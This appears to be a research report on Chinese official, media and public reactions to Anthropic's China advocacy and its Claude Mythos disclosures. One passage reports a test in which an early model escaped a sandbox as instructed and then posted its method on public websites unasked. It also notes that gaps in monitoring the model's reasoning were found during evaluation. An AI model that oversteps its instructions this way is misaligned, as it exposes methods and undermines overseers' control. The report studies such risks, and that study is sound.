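The ministry has commented at least four times on American AI companies or their accusations. When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, a spokesperson objected in general terms to using trade and technology as political weapons, and said this helped nobody. 李 reported the reply in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, which dismissed the ban as "commercial hype" in the headline, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*.

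The ministry responded more sharply in April 2026, after the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and told the US to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

When asked on 11 September about an Anthropic report on alleged China-linked activities, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China firmly opposed distortions of fact and attempts to smear it. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) quoted Mao's answer in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). The title is a complaint that Americans drag China into every argument about slowing AI down.

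Three days later a reporter asked Guo about Amodei's essay. According to ABC News, he replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, adds that Guo called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development. Guo does not name Amodei or accuse the US government of anything in either account.

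The ministry's tone seems to depend more on the charge than on who makes it. It angrily denied accusations of specific misconduct from both the White House and Anthropic, but responded to Anthropic's ownership rule and Amodei's essay with statements of principle. Guo's restraint in September may not mean that the ministry distinguishes a company from the American state, because Mao had complained of smears three days earlier, also in an answer about Anthropic. Four answers are too few to be sure, and the timing of Guo's second, ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump, may also have affected its tone.

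### Yuyuantantian's terms for talks

The most detailed reply appeared on 30 August, while the US and Chinese governments were preparing for talks on AI. 玉渊谭天's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), whose title means "Anthropic has caught the American disease", began with Anthropic's software. China's industry ministry had warned of a security "backdoor" in the programming tool Claude Code, which it said sent users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. The post added complaints from developers and criticised an option that lets the tool act without asking permission. This last criticism is weak, because users have to switch the option on and its name begins with "dangerously".

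The post also accused Washington of failing to restrain its own companies. The original plan for an executive order on frontier models was to give the government access for 90 days before release. The final version cut this to 30 days and stressed that participation was voluntary.

Yuyuantantian was most concerned with who gets to define a dangerous model. It pointed out that Anthropic helps to shape the regulation it is subject to, having spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and given $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risks. It predicted that money from Anthropic's stock-market listing would buy still more of this "power of definition", and argued that if one American company decided what was unsafe, its competitors would always end up in that category.

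The post set two conditions for substantive talks:

1. The two sides must agree on the line between real security threats and ordinary competition. They could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious harm, but normal research and business should be free from secret interference.
2. Washington must show that safety rules bind American companies before it asks China to limit releases or disclose risks. It should investigate those companies, make them publish the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and have third parties audit them.

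The post does not define "identification mechanisms", but the context suggests tools that detect a user's identity and location. System cards contain little about such tools, so an American company that wanted to meet the second condition would have to publish separate information about the data it collects and the customers it blocks.

The conditions are less hostile than the rest of the post. A government that considered all American talk of AI safety a trick would have no reason to propose joint tests and restrictions. But Washington would have to act first, and Beijing could keep asking for further proof.

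### The newspapers on Anthropic's motives

*Science and Technology Daily* had attacked Anthropic's *2028* paper three months earlier. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it appeared in the month the two presidents agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The fuller text, which the newspaper put online on 10 June, argues that a technology company should not advise its government on how to contain another country. It cites Anthropic's job advertisements for "geopolitical analysts", paying up to $295,000, as evidence that the company was investing in lobbying.

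The newspaper claimed that Anthropic had three commercial aims: to make Chinese models look derivative, to have Washington weaken its rivals, and to win help with sales abroad. It attributed the company's alleged anxiety to its prices. The article cited an American benchmarking firm's finding that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. It recommended that Anthropic lower its prices instead of hiring analysts.

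The price gap does give Anthropic a reason to fear Chinese competition. However, the newspaper claimed that Anthropic had advised tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation", and did not mention that the *2028* paper also supported safety talks with Chinese experts.

The *Global Times* editorial of 13 September did mention the offer. According to the Chinese text, which *Beijing Daily* reposted as 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), Amodei wanted to choke off China's technology first and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, on conditions. That is a hostile but recognisable summary of the lead-first argument. The editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" and grouped it with Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. It said the idea of discussing global safety while containing China was a delusion. It also argued that China, as a large supplier of open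 AI, could not be left out, and that trying to exclude it would make a loss of control more likely.

A longer news report, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and quoted his prediction that the proposed measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online carried the report.

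The experts in that report disagreed somewhat about Amodei's motives:

- Xiao Qian saw several, including a commercial one. Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and Amodei wanted restrictions that would protect his company's advantage.
- Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, thought the essay contradicted itself, because it admitted that slowing AI would require China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. He also thought Amodei's position reflected that of some American officials.
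- Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, described a broader incentive. If the public believes that AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation and political importance rise.

*Global Times* supported its case with American sceptics whom the BBC and *The Atlantic* had quoted. Americans were giving the same commercial explanation for the essay, so it was not purely a Chinese reaction to hostile advocacy.

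### Four readings that fit together badly

| Reading | Examples | What it implies about the US government | What it implies about American safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial self-interest | *Science and Technology Daily*; Xiao and Liu, in part | Little, if the company acts alone | The company may exaggerate the dangers to raise its own importance |
| Containment by the US state | *Global Times* editorial; Xiang, in part | It wants to keep China behind | Safety is a cover for restrictions |
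| Hypocrisy about safety | Yuyuantantian | It excuses its own companies from the rules it wants for China | They need outside audits before they count |
| Threat to joint governance | Guo Jiakun; also the *Global Times* editorial | Nothing definite | The dangers are real, but confrontation makes them harder to manage |

The explanations based on commercial self-interest and containment conflict most directly, because a purely commercial campaign is weak evidence of state hostility. Some Chinese writers reconcile them by saying that companies and the government support the same policy for different reasons. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, thought that officials wanted to preserve American dominance while companies wanted to stop competitors catching up. Yuyuantantian tied the companies' and government's aims more closely, arguing that Washington wanted China to accept an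 order that American companies had helped to define. On this view, a commercial motive is not reassuring. The Commerce Ministry argued similarly about distillation.

The sources that treat the advocacy as mainly commercial therefore have less authority than the two that connect it to the state. This pattern would damage reassurance the most. Guo, who had more authority than any newspaper, did not comment on motives.

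The other readings conflict too. Liu suggested that the danger is mostly marketing in the short term, which would mean that leaving China out of AI governance does little harm, yet the *Global Times* editorial warned that exclusion could lead to a loss of control. Critics also disagree about whether Anthropic believes what it says. *Science and Technology Daily* saw lobbying, whereas Yuyuantantian accepted that the company sincerely thinks it is right and considered its lack of self-doubt the greatest danger. These conflicts might suggest that Chinese commentators were collecting arguments against an opponent and had not reached a single assessment.

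### Chinese commentary on the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions gave Chinese commentators a reason to distinguish the company from the US government. On 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, the US defence secretary summoned it to demand that it remove its safeguards. Much of the Chinese response was amused. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, which surveyed this commentary, found that outlets enjoyed seeing a leading promoter of the "China AI threat" become a national security risk itself.

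Many commentators did treat Anthropic as a separate actor, but one too weak to matter. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes the view that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power". Some writers surveyed by the Atlantic Council pointed to Anthropic's decision that February to drop its safety policy's promise to pause training whenever a model reached a set danger threshold. They took this as proof that the state's priorities always override a company's ethics, although competition with other developers could explain the change equally well.

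Several analysts also applied the American warning about China's intelligence law to the United States. They asked why anyone should trust American AI more if the Pentagon can demand access to Claude. This affects safety disclosures because a Chinese reader could believe every word of a system card and still expect the US government to remove the safeguards it describes.

Some commentators blamed Anthropic's own advocacy for this. They argued that companies had strengthened the state's claim to control AI by telling Washington it was vital to national security. If so, advocacy could weaken reassurance by making Anthropic's promises harder to keep, even if nobody's opinion of its honesty changed. However, the Pentagon had its own reasons to want Claude, and the commentary does not show that the Pentagon would have behaved differently if Amodei had never mentioned China.

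State outlets drew different lessons. Yang's article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026), cited experts who feared an arms race and wanted clear international limits on military AI. A post by Yuyuantantian gave Anthropic much less credit. It described a struggle over who would command the model, left out the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had sought, and claimed that the company turned to lobbying after losing its place inside the government. The post thus presented the evidence that best separates Anthropic from the American state as another example of the company's ambition.

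### Whether the advocacy discredited the safety claims

The clearest evidence of a counter-signal would be a Chinese text that cites a company's advocacy against China as a reason to disbelieve what it says about safety. The *Global Times* editorial comes close. It grants that Amodei's essay looks like a rational statement about safety, but lists his demands on chips, distillation and model theft and concludes that the essay's real purpose is to hold China back.

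The editorial rejects Amodei's motives and his plan, but it accepts, as he does, that AI brings safety risks and could escape control, and calls this a problem for all humanity. It leaves out his promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, although Yuyuantantian had demanded third-party audits two weeks earlier. The two kinds of audit would examine different things, but a newspaper looking for signs of good faith could have mentioned the promise. Guancha did report it, in a milder article that set out all three of Amodei's steps.

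Yuyuantantian made the more damaging argument. It described Anthropic's unequal treatment of users in different regions as commercial competition disguised as safety, and argued from this that the company could not judge which models are dangerous. It then extended the objection to the controls Washington was proposing. In this argument, Anthropic's conduct towards China did count against its authority on safety, and against the US government's. But the post also relied heavily on the alleged backdoor, so it could have reached a similar conclusion even if Anthropic had never lobbied against China.

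Other writers discounted safety claims for reasons unrelated to China. Fudan CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published in June by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it asked laboratories to slow down or pause. Li Yong, a trade researcher interviewed by Qi, called the slowdown an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. By November, 元变量's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), a commentary on the news site Ifeng, had combined the two kinds of suspicion. It observed that Amodei's geopolitical demands repeatedly coincided with his company's interests, and considered his fitness to hold so much power a more urgent question than the safety of the models. The author has no official standing, but the commentary shows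 the reaction that the claim under test predicts.

These writers dismissed mainly Amodei's proposals. The editorial, the Yuyuantantian post and the *Science and Technology Daily* article do not discuss any system card or safety test. They give no sign that safety disclosures had reassured anyone, so they cannot show that advocacy cancelled that reassurance.

Governments may also have done more than companies to spread mistrust. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observed that the two governments increasingly agreed that AI safety was a strategic problem, but that their distrust was spreading to safety too. Its examples were mostly official measures. The Trump administration was considering extra security reviews of Chinese models, while China's national vulnerability database had classified a flaw in Claude as a deliberately planted backdoor, after which Alibaba banned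 the model internally. The centre feared that each such measure would prompt others in response and damage the dialogue.

### Public positions and private beliefs

Beijing had strategic reasons to make these statements, whatever it believed. Yuyuantantian's conditions could be an opening bid, since a government about to negotiate gains by asking for a lot. Criticising Amodei also let Beijing object to American policy without offending Trump, who had himself dismissed the calls for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. The frequent use of the commercial explanation in September is therefore poor evidence that officials privately discounted Amodei's essay.

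Some of them may still believe it. Zhang finds that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain American behaviour, look for a coordinated plot against China, and often overlook Americans' genuine convictions and disagreements with one another. Such analysts could sincerely see both a commercial motive and a government plan in the same essay, which would explain why so many articles allege both.

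Chinese officials' statements about risks at home may be a better guide to what they believe about the danger. ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, recently called for the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. An intelligence chief who thought American warnings were only a sales pitch would have little reason to ask for that.

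## How the disclosures about Claude Mythos were received in China

In September 2026 the same intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named two American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as a danger to China's infrastructure. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's hacking ability that April in some of its most detailed safety disclosures, and five weeks later it cited the same ability as a reason to keep China behind. Chinese readers could therefore have been reacting to the model, the disclosures or the advocacy.

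### What Anthropic published in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

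In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the model and its predecessor could attack known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so the researchers withheld most of the details and acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

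Outside evaluations confirmed Anthropic's general account of the model's cyber capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* called the model a major advance in developing attacks from known flaws. An official in Beijing therefore had good reason to believe that Anthropic was not inventing the danger to sell its product.

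The system card also described limits that Beijing might have found reassuring. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself. But it failed in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Anthropic warned that these results were a lower bound, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing power.

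### What the restricted release could tell Beijing

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively. Eleven partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also said its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back.

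Anthropic voluntarily gave up general sales of its best model, a costly signal of the kind CSET had credited it with before. China would also benefit from some of the fixes, because Chinese organisations use Linux and other open-source programs and can install the same updates as everyone else.

But the restrictions offered little protection against the people who had access. Anthropic monitored its partners' requests but didn't block dangerous ones, because it trusted the partners to use the model for defence. The main safeguard was the choice of partners, and the ones it named were all American. Anthropic also disclosed that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. Until developers fixed a flaw in Chinese systems, Anthropic could know about it when the systems' owners did not. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later acknowledged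 that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

The safety tests mostly concerned a different danger, that the model would act against its operators' wishes. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In one test, an early version escaped from a sandbox as instructed and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

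Beijing could see an escaped model as a shared problem, since the model might not stay within American networks. But better alignment would not reassure Beijing if it feared the model's operators more than the model itself.

### The Gatling gun

In a response that became well known, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who described himself as an industry veteran wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had brought out a fully automatic Gatling gun. He had studied what Anthropic published and believed it, and even overstated it, claiming that an American model could now mass-produce the weapons of a state hacking team overnight for about $50. Carlini and colleagues had given a similar figure for the single run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, but they had cautioned that the figure made sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took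 a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it.

The analyst thought Anthropic was hostile to China and pointed out that Glasswing included no Chinese security company. He worried that Americans would hoard flaws in the open-source code on which China's domestic software depends. He mostly proposed defensive measures, such as decoy systems to trap intruders, but he also wanted China to build a security model that could match Mythos.

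An expert Chinese reader found one of the disclosures about Claude Mythos credible and was alarmed by it. The disclosure gave this reader no reassurance for advocacy to undo, so the case doesn't fit the claim being tested, which assumes that safety disclosures reassure Chinese readers until advocacy undoes the effect.

Anthropic then used his alarm in its advocacy. Its policy paper of 14 May, *2028*, quoted the Gatling gun line in a passage on why Mythos made it more urgent for Washington to secure a lead, but did not mention his suspicions about Glasswing. A Chinese expert who saw this could conclude that admitting fear only gives Americans another argument for pressing their advantage.

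The April announcement had already made the same argument briefly. Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and put China first in a list of states behind cyberattacks. Anyone who read the whole announcement saw the disclosure and the advocacy together, so comparing Chinese reactions before and after the May paper would not isolate the effect of the advocacy.

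Anthropic can reasonably argue that if models like Mythos are coming anyway, it matters who builds the first one, and that the world was safer because Anthropic held its model back. But this argument depends on trusting the United States with the model in the meantime, and Beijing doubts that it can.

### Requests for access and fears of attack

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, retelling a *New York Times* report, adds that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. US officials inferred that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

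Others wanted China to have its own version. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that was too dangerous to leave in American hands alone. 360 could profit from a Chinese version, so his warning deserves the same suspicion as the American ones.

Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in The Information that the release of Mythos Preview had prompted DeepSeek to seek outside investment for the first time, citing three people familiar with its chief executive's thinking. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. Chinese companies could not buy access to the model, so DeepSeek presumably knew it mainly through what Anthropic and its testers had published. If the three people were right, news of a dangerous model that Anthropic had held back led a Chinese competitor to spend more on the AI race.

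In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon against their country. They also resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a fuller summary in Ukrainian, says the officials were also concerned about other American companies' models. It adds that Beijing planned no immediate action but was preparing responses, including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and spoke shortly before a summit, so they may have been passing on a warning Beijing wanted Washington to hear.

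The officials' question about Mythos Preview is easy to answer, because Anthropic did not sell the model to anyone for ordinary use. The question became harder in June, when the company offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards but still excluded Chinese-controlled companies.

Chen's article is the most authoritative statement on the record. It appeared on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator, under his name and title as minister of state security. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find flaws and write malicious software, which posed a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either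 model against China. Chen listed cyberattacks among six risks from AI, but the first was a threat to political security from rumours and "harmful information", so he might have worried even about a model that could not hack anything.

### Capability, exclusion or rhetoric

The alarm could have come from what Mythos can do, from Anthropic's refusal to share it, or from the company's language about China. Comparing countries, companies and dates helps to separate these causes, but no comparison separates them completely.

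Singapore is the most useful country to compare with China, because Anthropic does not describe it as an adversary. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Singapore's cybersecurity agency still sent formal notices to every operator of critical infrastructure, asking boards to reconsider their defences against AI. So the model's capability was enough to alarm a government without any hostile rhetoric. But Chinese officials had a more specific fear, that the United States would use the model against them, and the capability alone does not explain that.

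Chen's choice of models also suggests that capability mattered more to him than rhetoric. He named an OpenAI model alongside Anthropic's, although OpenAI had been selling to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore and defending the sales. His ministry took Anthropic's model seriously the day before the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay in a reply reported by Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). But neither company serves customers inside China, so this exclusion could also have influenced him.

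In the post that Zhang translated, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu named Anthropic as the company he least wanted to see control the most advanced AI. OpenAI also had very capable models, so capability does not explain this well. Anthropic's rhetoric could explain it, but so could its stricter ownership rule, and Liu's main complaint was about who would get to use AI.

The effect of exclusion is hard to separate from the effect of a tool's power, because people rarely resent being refused a weak tool. The closest thing to a test is the American order of June, which briefly shut out all foreigners, including cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The press in friendly countries complained about losing access, but the concern was reliance on American technology, not an American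 attack. Exclusion seems to cause fear of attack only where people already see the other side as an enemy.

Official anxiety was still growing in August, even though Chinese models had improved. In late June TechNews, a Taiwanese site, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a new model from Zhipu had caught up with Mythos on some security tasks. This is only weak evidence that the capability gap didn't cause the alarm, because officials could still fear Mythos once China had a similar model. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 in July also suggest that Chinese developers had not closed the gap in every area.

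Mythos's capabilities are the best explanation for why Chinese officials took it seriously. China's exclusion and Anthropic's rhetoric probably made them more likely to expect Americans to use the model against them, but years of hostility between the two governments would have encouraged that expectation anyway. Changing one factor at a time would help separate their effects. For instance, Anthropic could send Chinese infrastructure operators early warnings about flaws in their software without giving them the model. If official alarm fell while the company's rhetoric stayed the same, exclusion would be a more likely cause of the alarm than rhetoric.

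### Renewed interest in talks

Mythos may also have helped bring the two governments back to talks on AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author takes part in unofficial US–China exchanges on AI, argued this in May. AI safety had largely disappeared from the official agenda after a single meeting in 2024. On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when the two presidents met.

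The author compared this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped push governments towards limits on nuclear weapons. Both countries would be in danger if criminals or terrorists obtained a model that can automate attacks. If the US restricted access to such models and China did not, attackers could use a Chinese one, so each government has a reason to want controls in the other country.

This explanation rests mostly on timing, and the author admitted to having only fragments of information. It also concerns Washington's motives more than Beijing's. But Bloomberg's sources described the same combination in China, where officials feared Mythos and still wanted a "win-win" result from the AI talks. Alarm and willingness to cooperate can therefore increase together, so evidence that a disclosure frightened Beijing does not show that it made an agreement less likely.

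The episode also fits poorly with the lead-first argument. Geopolitechs attributed Washington's new urgency partly to the belief that China was only months behind, and Amodei had put the gap at six to 12 months. Some Chinese observers expect the United States to negotiate when its lead is small and to apply pressure when it is large. Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese analysts struggle to trust American safety proposals while Washington tightens chip controls. The claim under test predicts this distrust, but the analysts attribute it to government policy rather than a company's essays.

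### Doubts that have nothing to do with China

Even readers with no geopolitical quarrel with Anthropic had reasons to doubt the April disclosures, several of which came from the company itself. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that they no longer showed its limits, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and its own staff's opinions. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities or to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It was not confident that it had found all such problems.

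METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release, but Anthropic made the overall judgment of risk. Anthropic also removed some passages from the public version of the *Alignment Risk Update* because they might help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. It planned to show the full text to some outside reviewers, but readers in Beijing have only the public version. A Chinese official may therefore have good reason to doubt the assessment, and such doubt alone does not show that the company's advocacy caused it.

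## What Chinese readers and experts take from American AI companies

A ministry can assign someone to read an American company's essay in full, but most other people in China rely on translations or summaries, and translators often leave out the parts about China. Engineers, investors and ordinary readers may therefore have seen a much milder version of the advocacy that state media answered sharply, or none of it.

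### Four essays in the Chinese press

As a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, Calvin Duff analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and competition between the United States and China is a central theme of each. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the only author who runs a frontier AI developer.

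| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Share that mention US–China competition | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should stay dominant through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
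| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The US and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | 60% | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings grave risks, which people can defend against | Over 20 | 18% | Over 1 million |

In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". The next day, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised his warnings faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's arguments.

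Many others in China would not have known that. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US–China competition, nearly always in passing. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%, or about four articles.

Some writers softened the hostile passages and others cut them. One summary of Amodei's essay discussed the misuse of AI to seize power but did not mention the Chinese government, which Amodei named. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". AI Era abridged the timeline in "AI 2027" by dropping everything about China. The financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated nearly all of Amodei's essay, including his general remarks on authoritarian misuse, but omitted the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat.

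Duff doubts that the state ordered these cuts, because all four originals seem to be freely accessible in mainland China and some outlets reported the passages about China. Editors may have censored themselves or thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

The claim being tested requires that people in China hear the advocacy, and many readers of these essays seem not to have heard it. The cuts removed what was most likely to alarm a Chinese reader and kept the warnings that show an American executive taking the dangers seriously, so people who read Amodei's essay on Wall Street News got a more reassuring version than the one he wrote.

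Duff counted articles but did not measure what their readers believed. AI Frontiers describes the coverage as sympathetic, but a summary that takes no position is weak evidence of sympathy. Readers could also have known what the articles left out, since Amodei had been arguing publicly for chip controls for a year. The four texts are essays, so the study does not show how Chinese outlets cover system cards or submissions to the US government.

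Duff's figures describe a period when Chinese coverage of Amodei came mostly from technology and finance writers, and they may not hold after state media took an interest in him. The study came out on 18 May, four days after Anthropic's *2028* paper and before that summer's clashes over Moonshot and distillation. In September the *Global Times* editorial on Amodei's next major essay listed his demands on chips and left out his promise to admit outside evaluators, the reverse of what AI Era had done.

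### Public opinion on AI and the United States

Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI but also recognizes its risks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, asked roughly 865 people in China how much they agreed with statements about AI's benefits and risks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged 5.24 for the benefits and 4.56 for the risks, both above the midpoint.

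Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and AI researchers. Four-fifths expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could threaten the human race. But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. The students gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Beijing officially favours cooperation, so some may have given the answer they thought was safe.

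Most Chinese people distrusted the United States before the companies' accusations of 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, in which 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller survey the previous summer. Of those who saw a threat, 83% cited Taiwan and 80% cited economics and trade. OpenAI's letter to Congress about distillation and Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies both came in February 2026, after the survey ended, so they cannot explain the rise.

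Because distrust is already so high, one more hostile essay can do less damage. Yet 68% of the same sample thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) similarly found that respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China, but they still supported economic cooperation. A Chinese reader can therefore accept the most hostile interpretation of American advocacy and still want an agreement.

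### Experiments on hostile statements

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how American AI companies' statements affect Chinese opinion. The closest one, in Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, concerns criticism by Western governments. The experiment ran in two online surveys in 2021, with about 3,000 and 2,440 respondents. Each respondent read one of three statements at random: that Western governments often criticise China's human rights record, that they often criticise its economic policies, or that they criticise China but also praise its success in reducing poverty. Respondents then chose what they thought motivated such criticism.

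Whichever statement they read, most respondents chose fear of China's rise as the motive (58% in the first survey and 60% in the second). A quarter chose a desire to contain China, and only about 2% chose the motive Western governments give, which is wanting a more liberal China. The choice of statement changed these answers slightly. In the first survey, reading human rights criticism instead of economic criticism roughly doubled the odds that people would blame a misunderstanding rather than fear of China's rise, but only 5% of all respondents blamed a misunderstanding.

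A company might soften a hawkish document a little by adding a friendly passage. In the second survey, the odds of choosing containment over fear of China's rise were about a quarter lower among people who read praise alongside the criticism than among people who read only economic criticism. The first survey showed a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. But a Western government gives up much less by praising China for reducing poverty than Anthropic would by offering to share chips.

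Gueorguiev concluded that Chinese internet users resent such criticism but rarely change their views of US–China relations because of it. In both surveys, about 87% thought arguments for future cooperation were at least possibly worth hearing. Respondents who saw containment as the motive for the criticism were less open to such arguments, but in the first survey the difference was only about 0.05 points on a four-point scale. These results are evidence against a large effect from hostile words, but they do not rule one out, because Gueorguiev had no comparison group that read no criticism.

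Economic pressure seems to matter more than words. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021) surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019, during the US–China trade war, and gave them different hypothetical outcomes of the dispute. Respondents approved of their government standing firm because it protected China's reputation for resolve, but approved less when standing firm hurt the economy. They gave economic losses less than a fifth of the weight they gave reputation in August, and about half in January, after the trade war had escalated. Chip controls apply economic pressure, as tariffs do, so Chinese opinion may respond more to the controls companies lobby for than to the lobbying itself.

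Other experiments test how Chinese citizens respond to what their own government says. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments about China's territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

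This gives Beijing a reason to play down an American company's hostility when it wants to negotiate, since loud complaints would make a later compromise look weak. But public opinion probably constrains Beijing only loosely. *Can China Back Down?* presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan, and their answers suggested that leaders could calm public anger by, for example, invoking China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. If leaders can manage public opinion this well, ordinary readers' views of Anthropic will have only a limited effect on policy.

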